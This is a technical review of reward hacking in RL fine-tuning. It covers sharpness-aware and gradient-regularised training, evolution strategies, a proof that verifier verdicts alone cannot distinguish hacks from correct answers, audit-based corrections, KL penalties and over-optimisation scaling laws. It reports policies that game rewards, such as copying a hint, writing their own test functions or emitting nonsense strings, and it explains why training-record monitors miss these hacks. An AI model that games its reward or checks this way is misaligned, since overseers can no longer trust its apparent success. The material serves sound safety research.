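*Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* directly targets reward hacking. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through a series of small changes. Trainers can fine-tune it with a reward model that scores the finished image. Both models are differentiable, so trainers can trace the reward's gradient back through the image to the diffusion model's parameters. The reward model may then give a higher score for tiny pixel changes that do not improve the image.

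Kim and Sim compare this to an adversarial attack, in which an imperceptible change to an image fools a classifier. Their remedy replaces the reward $r(x)$ of an image $x$ with the lowest reward among nearby images:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}r(x+\delta)\approx r\Big(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\Big)\approx r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\|.$$

The method shifts each finished image slightly in the direction that lowers its score fastest, then computes the reward's gradient at the shifted image, without changing the reward model. The full version also applies SAM to the diffusion model's parameters.

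Smoothing over images penalises how fast the reward changes with the image, $\nabla_x r$, whereas gradient regularisation penalises how fast it changes with the parameters. Smoothing therefore still acts where the reward is steep but the policy gradient is small, which can happen because the parameters barely control the steepest direction or because gradients for different prompts cancel. However, it requires a reward that is differentiable with respect to a continuous output. Gradient regularisation requires only scores, so it also works for text, which consists of discrete tokens, and for rule-based verifiers, which have no useful derivative.

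Kim and Sim first tracked the sharpness of the reward while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 against the reward model HPSv2. They used two other models of human preference, PickScore and ImageReward, as substitutes for the true reward. Scores from both tended to be lower when the reward was sharper, with correlations of $-0.80$ and $-0.67$. Like the summarisation curves of Ackermann and colleagues, these measurements come from a single run and cannot show that sharpness caused the lower scores.

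An ablation provides stronger evidence because it varies the smoothing. The table gives the PickScore for four fine-tuning algorithms, none of which trained on PickScore. Stable Diffusion scored 20.55 before fine-tuning.

| Algorithm | No smoothing | Images only | Parameters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 20.67 | 20.82 | 20.78 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 20.35 | 21.22 | 21.43 | 21.53 |
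| ReFL | 21.96 | 22.01 | 22.01 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 21.91 | 21.83 | 21.83 | 21.92 |

AlignProp showed the clearest hacking. Without smoothing, it raised the HPSv2 score but lowered the PickScore below its starting value. Smoothing only the parameters, the part closest to gradient regularisation, reversed this decline and did better than smoothing only the images. For DRTune, smoothing only the parameters slightly lowered both the PickScore and the training reward.

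Better optimisation could also explain the AlignProp result, since smoothing raised the *training* reward too, from about 25 to 32. ReFL without smoothing reached a training reward of 35 and an even higher PickScore, which suggests that the two scores largely agree on these images. Comparing PickScores at equal training rewards would distinguish reduced reward hacking from better optimisation.

In a study of two larger models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, 17 people preferred the smoothed versions 57–65% of the time for visual quality and 57–68% of the time for how well the image matched the prompt. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study is too small to be conclusive.

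The benefit does not seem to come from keeping the model near its starting point. The appendix to *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* reports a standard measure of the distance between the fine-tuned model's set of images and the original model's. Smoothing reduced this distance from 76 to 49 with ReFL but increased it from 89 to 93 with DRTune.

### Noise in the parameters

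Evolution strategies seek flat regions without computing gradients. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) make 30 copies of a language model, add different random noise to each copy's parameters and score the results. They then move the original model's parameters towards the noise that scored well. This maximises the average reward over a neighbourhood of those parameters. In the earlier example with two peaks, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would lower the average reward from 1.0 to 0.71 at the sharp summit but leave it at about 0.90 at the flat one.

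One of their experiments used a reward that was easy to hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered simple questions and was rewarded only for how closely its answer matched the length of the shortest correct answer. With a KL coefficient of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies reached a similar reward with no KL penalty and never produced such strings in two settings with four runs each.

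Qiu and colleagues suggest that a hacked solution usually lacks good solutions around it, which is essentially the argument for gradient regularisation. But they point out that GRPO samples every token at random, which gives it many chances to produce a nonsense symbol, while their evolution strategies always chose the most likely token. That difference could explain the result without any role for flatness, and they say their smoothing hypothesis still lacks direct evidence. One test would be to add the same noise to the hacked GRPO policies and see whether their reward falls faster than that of honest ones.

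Evolution strategies do not keep the policy close to its starting parameters. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the parameters move 41 to 44 times as far as with GRPO, perhaps partly along directions that hardly affect the reward. This drift can change behaviour on other tasks. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), training on mathematics shifted a model's answers to chemistry questions by a KL divergence of 0.62 with evolution strategies and 0.01 with GRPO.

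### How much of this concerns hacking

The image experiments most strongly support a link between flatness and less hacking, because smoothing the parameters alone improved the independent score in three of four algorithms. However, they used continuous outputs, where the theory fits best. The experiment with evolution strategies extends the link to text, but only for one simple reward, and the cause is unresolved. Flat-RLVR is evidence that SAM keeps answers varied. GRPO-SG and logits-SAM improved accuracy and preference scores but were not tested for hacking.

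In the most direct test of SAM on language models so far, Deng and colleagues found that SAM delayed the hacking of a reliable loophole but did not prevent it.

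## Why verifier feedback alone cannot guarantee less hacking

Gradient penalties and SAM have prevented reward hacking in some experiments and only delayed it in others. Moya and colleagues prove that no tuning rule that uses only the verifier's verdicts can work on every task. A method with only that information cannot distinguish a hack that the verifier accepts from a correct answer.

### When accepted errors spread

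Their analysis uses a fixed verifier that returns 0 or 1 and accepts every correct response. Each response is then correct, hacked (accepted but wrong) or rejected. The policy's probabilities of these outcomes, averaged over prompts, are $p_c$, $p_h$ and $p_r$. The average reward $J$ equals the acceptance rate $p=p_c+p_h$, so it does not depend on the hacked share of accepted responses, $q=p_h/p$.

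The parameters follow the exact policy gradient continuously, so $\dot\phi=g$, where the dot means the rate of change over training time. Acceptance rises at the rate $\|g\|^2$ and never falls. Correctness, $p_c=p(1-q)$, changes at the rate

$$\dot p_c=(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q.$$

The first term is the gain from passing the verifier more often, and the second is the loss from hacks making up a growing share of the accepted responses. By Proposition 3.1, reward hacking occurs during a run if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment.

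Proposition 3.2 explains when the hacked share grows. Let $s_c$, $s_h$ and $s_r$ be the gradients of $\log p_c$, $\log p_h$ and $\log p_r$, and let $z=\log(p_h/p_c)$, which rises and falls with $q$. The gradient of $z$ is $s_h-s_c$, so $\dot z=(s_h-s_c)\cdot g$. The policy gradient itself points from the rejected responses towards the accepted ones:

$$g=p(1-p)\big[(1-q)\,s_c+q\,s_h-s_r\big].$$

Substituting this and collecting terms gives

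$$\dot z=p(1-p)\Big[(s_h-s_c)\cdot(s_c-s_r)+q\,\|s_h-s_c\|^2\Big].$$

Moya and colleagues call the term with $q$ the *hack bias*. It is never negative. If the group gradients stay the same, it grows with the hacked share, because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. The other term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. Suppose rejected programs tend to be long, correct ones shorter and hacks shortest. A policy that learns to write shorter programs will pass more often, but it will also become more likely to hack.

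In the simplest case, a policy has one prompt and three responses, each with its own adjustable score. The leakage is then $-1$ and the hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of the accepted responses. In a neural network, responses share parameters, and the leakage can be positive or negative.

Moya and colleagues varied the leakage in a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which the policy receives a prompt, gives one response and gets a reward. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct, 16 hacked and 16 rejected responses. The policy scored every response from four features, using four shared parameters. The features averaged $(1,-1,0,0)$ for correct responses, $(1,1,0,0)$ for hacks and $(0,\mu,0,0)$ for rejected responses. The runs began with an acceptance rate of two thirds and a hacked share of 30%, which makes the initial hack bias 1.2.

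| $\mu$ | Initial leakage | Correctness as acceptance rose |
|---|---|---|
| $-1.5$ | $+1$ | Rose briefly, then fell |
| $-0.5$ | $-1$ | Rose at first, fell later |
| $0.5$ | $-3$ | Rose throughout |

All three rows had the same correct and hacked responses and differed only in the rejected ones, which determined whether and when the policy began to hack. The initial mix also affected the outcome. At $\mu=-0.5$, correctness rose throughout when the hacked share started at 10% and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

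### Swapping the labels

Trainers would need to know which accepted responses are wrong to use the growth formula. Moya and colleagues ask what trainers could learn from a complete training record, which contains every prompt, response, verdict, parameter and probability, along with anything a program could compute from them, including the gradient norm.

Two worlds can have the same verifier but differ in which accepted responses are correct. In the first, some accepted responses are correct and the others are hacks. In the second, these labels are swapped. Rejected responses are wrong in both worlds, so the verifier accepts every correct response in either one, and its verdicts are compatible with both.

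Now train the same initial policy in each world, with the same method and the same random choices.

1. The policy receives the same first prompt and writes the same response.
2. The verifier gives the same verdict, because the verdict does not depend on the true label.
3. The reward, its gradient, its Hessian and any penalty computed from them are also the same, so the parameters change in the same way.
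4. The two policies are still identical at the next step, and the same reasoning applies again.

The two runs therefore match throughout, but the probability of hacking in one world is the probability of a correct response in the other. If the method makes hacks rarer in the first world without making correct responses rarer, the same run in the second world makes correct responses rarer and does not reduce hacks. No method can therefore succeed in both worlds (Proposition 4.3). This also holds for randomised methods, because their random choices carry no information about which world is real.

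The proposition concerns rates of change at each moment, but the exchange also works for the net change over a whole run and for comparisons between methods. If a regularised run ends with fewer hacks than an unregularised run and at least as many correct responses, then in the other world it ends with fewer correct responses than the unregularised one. So regularisation is not guaranteed in general even to improve on unregularised training.

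Two related results concern monitoring. Proposition 4.1 compares a world in which every accepted response is correct with one that contains hacks. The training records are again the same in both, so any alarm based on them, including one triggered by a rising gradient norm, goes off equally often in each world. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate. Proposition 4.2 supposes that the trainers already know there are hacks and want to find them. For any accepted response, a monitor's guess about its correctness is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

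*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar result about agents in general. No strategy is safe without some assumption about how the reward can go wrong. For example, if a robot observes a high reward while standing in the shower, the reading may be faulty. But if it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be the faulty one.

### What this means for gradient regularisation

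Continuous ascent on the penalised objective follows

$$\dot\phi=g-2\gamma Hg,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$. Neither $g$ nor $H$ changes when the labels swap, so the exchange argument covers gradient regularisation at any strength. Acceptance is also one minus the probability of rejection, so $g=-\nabla p_r$. The gradient norm measures how strongly the probability of *rejection* responds to the parameters, and one can calculate it without knowing anything about which accepted responses are wrong.

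In the extreme case where the verifier accepts every response, the reward is 1 at every parameter setting. The gradient and the Hessian are therefore zero, and the penalty has no effect, even if most responses are wrong. The argument also applies to KL penalties, although they limit how far the hack probability can move from that of the reference model.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that verifier feedback alone cannot guarantee less hacking under every labelling compatible with the verifier. Many of these labellings are absurd, such as one that counts the accepted answer to a sum as correct only if the arithmetic is wrong. Any knowledge that excludes one of the two worlds removes the obstacle, though a method must still be shown to work in the worlds that remain. The smoothness assumptions of Ackermann and colleagues are knowledge of this kind, and Moya and colleagues state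 that their result does not contradict that paper's theory or experiments.

Gradient regularisation can therefore succeed on tasks where the hacks are sharp. The GSM8K runs with a language-model judge may be an example, since the penalty prevented a collapse there even though its strength had not been tuned for the task. But if the correct solutions are the sharp ones, the penalty discourages them.

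Trainers can also bring in information about correctness when they choose settings. On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues used win rate to tune $\gamma$ and to decide when to stop each run, so the theorem applies to the penalty alone but not to their whole procedure.

A better check can supply the missing information without labelling any responses. For example, the stricter train-puzzle verifier of Helff and colleagues renames the trains, after which a real rule still works but a list of names fails. The labels can be swapped only among responses that the verifier accepts, so rejecting the lists breaks the symmetry between the two worlds.

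### Gradient regularisation in the bandits

Moya and colleagues then tested gradient regularisation in the bandit with $\mu=-0.5$, starting with a probability of one third for each group. They computed the gradient and Hessian exactly by summing over all 384 combinations of prompt and response, and repeated each run with ten random draws of the features. Each run lasted one unit of training time, and they recorded the policy every 0.01 units. The table gives the share of recorded moments at which hacks were becoming rarer and correctness was not falling.

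| $\gamma$ | Original labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | Over 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | Under 25% | 0% |

With the original labels, only the strongest penalty met both conditions, and it did so for less than a quarter of the run. With the labels swapped, ordinary training met them throughout the run and a strong penalty never did. Changing $\gamma$ changed which labelling benefited, and a trainer could not have used the training record to decide which value to choose.

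The features explain why the penalty favoured the original labels. Calculated from the group averages, the length of the gradient is roughly

$$\|g\|\approx p(1-p)\sqrt{1+\big(2q-\tfrac12\big)^2}.$$

At an acceptance rate of two thirds, this measure of sharpness is 0.40 if all the accepted responses are hacks and 0.25 if all are correct. The hacks are sharper, so the penalty should work on the kind of problem defined by the original labels. With the reward gradient alone, the hack probability initially rises by 0.068 per unit of time and correctness falls by 0.006. With the penalty added at $\gamma=16$, the hack probability initially falls by about 0.04 per unit of time and correctness rises by about 0.20.

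This advantage did not last, because lowering the hacked share towards a quarter is only one way to shorten the gradient. Raising acceptance also shortens it, and makes both hacks and correct responses more common. The push against hacks faded sooner, and the probabilities of hacks and correct responses then both rose. Even if that push had persisted, it would not have taken the hacked share below a quarter, because under the formula, removing more hacks beyond that point lengthens the gradient again.

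The penalty also had to be very strong. At $\gamma=16$, its contribution to the first update was about three times as long as the reward gradient, and at $\gamma=4$ it was about 0.8 times as long. These values of $\gamma$ can't be compared with those used for language models, which range from 0.001 to 0.1, because gradients in the two settings differ in scale. The ratio of the penalty contribution's length to the reward gradient's length would be comparable, but Ackermann and colleagues do not report it.

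A comparison of several methods ran ten times as long, with average features of $(4,-1,0,0)$ for correct responses and $(4,1,0,0)$ for hacks. The hack probability rose both with gradient regularisation at $\gamma=16$ and with no correction. It also rose in both cases when a small neural network with 16 hidden units scored the responses.

The result with the four-parameter policy is unsurprising because the penalty barely favoured correct responses. When the first feature is 4 instead of 1, cutting the hacked share from a half to a quarter shortens the gradient by less than 1%, compared with 11% in the earlier bandit. Moya and colleagues chose these features to make a different method harder to apply, so the test provides little evidence about how gradient regularisation would perform where hacks are distinctly sharp.

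### From bandits to language models

The exchange argument applies unchanged to language models. It works one training step at a time, so it holds with sampled responses, Adam and gradient clipping, as long as none of them uses the true labels. The growth formula is exact only for continuous training on exact gradients, but in the bandits, ordinary gradient steps stayed close to the continuous path, differing by around 0.01 at the largest learning rate tested.

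Whether hacking grows or shrinks in a small model does not reliably predict what happens in other settings. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of each one exactly. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each of 64 problems. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's error rate fixed.

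Before reinforcement learning, hacks made up about 13% of accepted answers. After training with Adam, they made up 2.5% when every problem had a different accepted error and 16% when all the problems shared one. At three times the learning rate, the hacked share rose by 60 percentage points in the shared case. Plain gradient descent raised it to 100%. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the error no longer affected the hacked share.

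The cause is that the problems share parameters. If a wrong answer passes on one problem, training makes it more likely on the others too, but training on problems whose verifiers reject it makes it less likely. This interaction is simple in a bandit with eight prompts and four parameters, and far more complicated in a language model. The bandit results therefore show that gradient regularisation can fail with exact gradients, but not how often it will fail in practice.

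*Wrong the Same Way* also notes that the hacked share across all prompts together, which Moya and colleagues measure, can change even when no single prompt's share does. Suppose one prompt has an acceptance rate of 50% and 10% of its accepted answers are hacks, while another has an acceptance rate of 10% and 50% of its accepted answers are hacks. The combined hacked share is 17%. If the second prompt's acceptance rate rises to 90% and each prompt's own share stays the same, the combined share becomes 36%. Also reporting the average of the separate shares would avoid this confusion.

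### Using audits to break the tie

Moya and colleagues propose getting the missing information from *audits*, which check whether an accepted response is actually correct. A single audit rules out one of the two worlds above, because every accepted response is correct in one and incorrect in the other. It cannot distinguish worlds that differ only on unaudited responses, so more audits give more protection.

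The obvious way to use audits is to estimate $\nabla p_h$ and subtract a multiple of it from the update. But correct and hacked responses share parameters, so this may suppress both, as it did at the start of the longer bandit comparison. *Projected audit correction* (PAC) first removes the part of $\nabla p_h$ that lies along the reward gradient. The correction is

$$u=-\lambda\Big(\nabla p_h-\frac{g\cdot\nabla p_h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\Big),$$

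where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Because $u$ is perpendicular to $g$, acceptance keeps rising at the same rate as before. Whatever the correction takes away from hacks, it must therefore give to correct responses.

For example, at the start of the first bandit, the first two components of $g$ are $(0.222, 0.111)$ and those of $\nabla p_h$ are $(0.111, 0.389)$; the others are zero. Removing the part of $\nabla p_h$ along $g$ leaves $(-0.133, 0.267)$, whose squared length is 0.089. Without a correction, the hack probability rises by 0.068 per unit of time, so any $\lambda$ above 0.76 makes it fall. At $\lambda=1$, it falls by 0.021 and correctness rises by 0.083. Acceptance rises by 0.062, the same as without the correction.

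Theorem 5.1 extends this to a period of training, if the audits cover all the hacks the policy produces and the correction stays strong enough:

$$q(t)\le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0)+\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big).$$

Here $D$ is an upper limit on the pressure towards hacks from the verifier's reward, and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the correction's effectiveness. The initial hacked share decays exponentially, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves a smaller remainder. In practice, trainers can audit each accepted response with probability $\rho$ and weight each hack they find by $1/\rho$. This gives the right correction on average, but the estimate is noisier when audits are rarer.

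### A small language model and a faulty verifier

Moya and colleagues tested PAC on Qwen2-0.5B with a task that replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits, according to rules in the prompt. A correct answer has all twelve output digits right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so copying it was a hack. The model first learned from a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected examples. It then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds, generating 320 responses in all. The table gives average results on test prompts over five runs.

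| Training | Audited | Accepted | Correct | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Unprojected correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| PAC | All | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Unprojected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| PAC | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

GRPO alone produced nearly perfect rewards and almost no correct answers. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses, or 72 per run on average, was enough to reverse this. The projection sped up learning but did not change the final result. With full auditing, PAC reached 85.0% correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% without the projection.

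The experiment did not include gradient regularisation and set the KL penalty to zero, so it gives no direct comparison with either. The test also favoured audits, because the policy already answered correctly 30.5% of the time, there was one main hack, and each correction moved the parameters at least as far as the optimiser's own step. Running gradient regularisation on the same task would take little compute and would show whether copying a hint is a sharp enough hack for the regularisation to prevent.

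### Audits on larger models

Fixing some verifier errors helps much more than fixing others. *Wrong the Same Way* compares two verifier repairs that removed equally many accepted errors. Removing a wrong answer shared by all the problems led to 98.7% true accuracy, while removing errors specific to each problem led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied which responses to audit when training Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. The model could cheat by supplying its own test function, and about a quarter of its responses were hacks at the start. After 40 steps of training with audits of a random third of the accepted responses and a fixed penalty for each hack found, 46–56% of responses were hacks, compared with 53% without audits.

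Auditing worked much better when it started with the prompts that had the fewest accepted responses. GRPO rewards a hack most when few other responses in its group pass. The original GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of 16, a lone accepted hack has an advantage of 3.75, while a hack among 12 accepted responses has an advantage of 0.56. Auditing in this order nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps, using roughly half as many audits.

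Random audits can also work if trainers give extra weight to the hacks they find, as Moya and colleagues do. On Countdown-Code, with Qwen2.5-3B, one such method reduced hacking to below 1% of responses. However, the resulting policies' solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of policies trained with targeted audits, partly because noisy corrections left more answers unfinished. Both tasks had an easy and reliable way to check the audited responses. An auditor that misses some kinds of hack would leave those hacks indistinguishable from correct answers, and the exchange argument would apply to them again.

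## Comparison with KL penalties and reward-model ensembles

Audits require a reliable way to check individual responses, which many tasks lack. Two older defences against reward hacking, KL penalties and reward-model ensembles, do not need such checks. A KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference model, and an ensemble scores each response with several reward models instead of one. A KL penalty responds to distance from the reference model, an ensemble to disagreement between reward models, and gradient regularisation to steepness in the reward, so one method may prevent a hack that another misses.

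### What a KL penalty leaves unchanged

For one prompt, the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde R(y)/\beta}$. Dividing the probabilities of two responses gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(y_1)-\tilde R(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If both responses earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds between them stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. A hack that passes a verifier earns the same reward as a correct answer, so the penalty cannot separate the two. For example, if the reference model answers a prompt correctly 30% of the time, hacks 20% of the time and otherwise fails the check, the odds of a correct answer against a hack stay at 3 to 2.

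| Policy | Correct | Hacked | Rejected | Hacked share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 40% |
| Optimum at $\beta=1$ | 43.9% | 29.2% | 26.9% | 40% |
| Optimum at $\beta=0.3$ | 57.9% | 38.6% | 3.4% | 40% |
| Optimum at $\beta=0.05$ | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 40% |

With a verifier that returns 0 or 1 and accepts every correct response, weakening the KL penalty never makes correct answers rarer at the optimum. If hacks become twice as common, so do correct answers. If correctness falls during such a run, training must not have reached the optimum.

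When learned reward models or judges give graded scores, the optimum itself can favour hacks. If a hack scores 0.2 above an honest answer, the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of the hack relative to the honest answer by about 7. At $\beta=0.05$ it multiplies them by about 55, so a hack that was a hundredth as likely as the honest answer becomes about half as likely.

Ordinary policy-gradient training can change the odds between two responses even when their rewards are equal. Li and colleagues show in *Wrong the Same Way* that, for a policy with a separate adjustable score for each response, the log-odds between two accepted responses change at the rate $(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-p)$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are their probabilities and $p$ is the acceptance rate. The more common response therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other. A KL penalty resists this drift, whether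 it favours hacks or correct answers.

### How far a penalised policy can move

Moya and colleagues derive a limit on how much a KL penalty lets the hack probability change. Write $K$ for the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, averaged over prompts. Exact gradient ascent never lowers the penalised objective $p-\beta K$, and a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model has $K=0$ at the outset. Therefore

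$$K\le\frac{p(t)-p(0)}{\beta}\le\frac{1-p(0)}{\beta}.$$

Pinsker's inequality turns a limit on $K$ into a limit on the hack probability $p_h$:

$$|p_h-p_{h,\mathrm{ref}}|\le\sqrt{K/2}.$$

At common penalty strengths, this limit rules nothing out. If the verifier accepts half the responses at the start and $\beta=0.05$, then $K$ may reach $0.5/0.05=10$, which gives a limit of $\sqrt{10/2}\approx 2.24$, and no probability can change by more than 1 anyway. The limit excludes something only when $K$ is below 2, which requires $\beta$ above 0.25. To guarantee that the hack probability changes by no more than 0.1, trainers would need $\beta=25$, and at that strength the optimal policy raises acceptance only from 50% to 51%.

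A KL penalty can leave a policy enough room to hack the reward. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1 and appears in 0.1% of the reference model's responses, which earn 0.5 on average. A policy that always uses this hack has a KL divergence of $\log 1000\approx6.9$ from the reference model. At $\beta=0.05$ the penalty is 0.35, so the policy's penalised reward is 0.65, still above the reference model's 0.5. The best policy would reach 0.97, so perfect optimisation would not produce the hacking policy, but imperfect training could still end there. With $\beta$ above 0.072, the hacking policy would score worse than the reference model.

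The strength of a KL penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs on grade-school mathematics, a response could earn up to 5 points, so their $\beta$ of 0.05 was as weak as 0.01 would be on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradient regularisation does not limit divergence from the reference model in this way.

### Over-optimisation curves

The case for limiting distance is mainly empirical, and much of it goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced human annotators with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy using both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one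 with the highest proxy score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

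Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The score falls back to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, or 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. A trainer would need the gold score to find the peak and stop there.

More preference data and larger reward models gave higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. Gold scores for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points.

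The KL penalty did not help much in this study. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty's strength, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run earlier. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and later evidence gives the warning some support. On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run at a favourable point, with or without a penalty, so a KL penalty that only imitated early stopping should have added almost nothing. Instead, it raised the win rate by 6 points for the 1.5B model and 9 points for the 3B model. They tuned $\beta$ at both sizes, though the 3B gain rests on a single run of each method.

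Gao and colleagues also made an observation that anticipates Reference Resets. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, implicitly penalises distance from a *recent* policy. For reasons they could not explain, this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on distance from the initial policy.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also cautions against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, and a policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither proxy nor gold reward. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence could therefore mislead when comparing gradient regularisation with a KL penalty, because only the penalty is meant to keep that divergence small. Comparing them at equal proxy reward would be fairer.

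The curves have held up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods. The formula fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation occurred even without a reward model, and correcting for response length did not prevent it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a new law that includes the amount of preference data. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97–99% of the variation in performance.

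A simple model accounts for part of the gap between proxy and gold scores. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Among responses whose proxy score is one point above average, the gold score is above average by only

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points. If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. But half of a gain is still a gain, so under this model the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they saw must come from errors of another kind.

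### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty may fail to prevent reward hacking when the proxy reward's error is usually small but occasionally enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider proxies whose scores on the reference model's responses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential function. They prove that for any average proxy reward, however high, some policy achieves it with a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

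The construction gives a tiny probability to an extreme response. Say the response scores $t$ points above normal, and the policy uses it once in every $t$ attempts. The average reward goes up by 1. If the reference model produces such a response with probability $q$, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac1t\log\frac{1}{t\,q}.$$

With a heavy tail such as $q=t^{-3}$, the divergence is about 0.014 for $t=1{,}000$ and 0.00003 for $t=1{,}000{,}000$. At $\beta=0.05$, the penalty is less than a thousandth of a point for a whole point of reward. True quality hardly changes, because 999 of every 1,000 responses are the same as before. With an exponential tail, $q=e^{-t}$, the divergence stays close to 1 however large $t$ becomes, so the penalty remains effective.

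Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They acknowledge that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. A length bias, for instance, depends systematically on the response.

To find out which case applies, they examined Starling 7B-alpha and a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence.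 These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, though both are small by current standards and the search covered only short sequences.

This failure cannot occur when the reward is bounded, as it is with verifiers that return 0 or 1 and judges that score from 1 to 5. The hacks of such rewards that Ackermann, Helff, Khalifa and their colleagues describe must therefore work differently.

Gradient regularisation treats a rare, extreme response differently. In an invented example, a single parameter sets the probability $p$ that the policy gives a response worth $t$ points instead of one worth nothing. The average reward is $pt$, and its slope with respect to the parameter is $p(1-p)t$, which for small $p$ almost equals the reward gained so far. If that gain is $c$, the penalised objective is about $c-\gamma c^2$, which peaks at $c=1/(2\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $t=1{,}000$, training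 stops at a gain of about 5 points. If the reference policy gives the high-reward response with probability $q=t^{-3}$, the KL divergence at that point is only 0.08.

This protection is limited in two ways. At $\gamma=0.001$, the value used in the mathematics runs, the penalty is too weak to halt training unless the response is worth more than about 5,200 points. And if the policy already gives the extreme response nearly every time, the slope is again close to zero and the penalty no longer discourages that response.

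### When the reference model's mix is worth keeping

Since a KL penalty preserves the reference model's balance of hacks and correct answers, it helps only if training would otherwise shift that balance towards hacks. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, whether training did so depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

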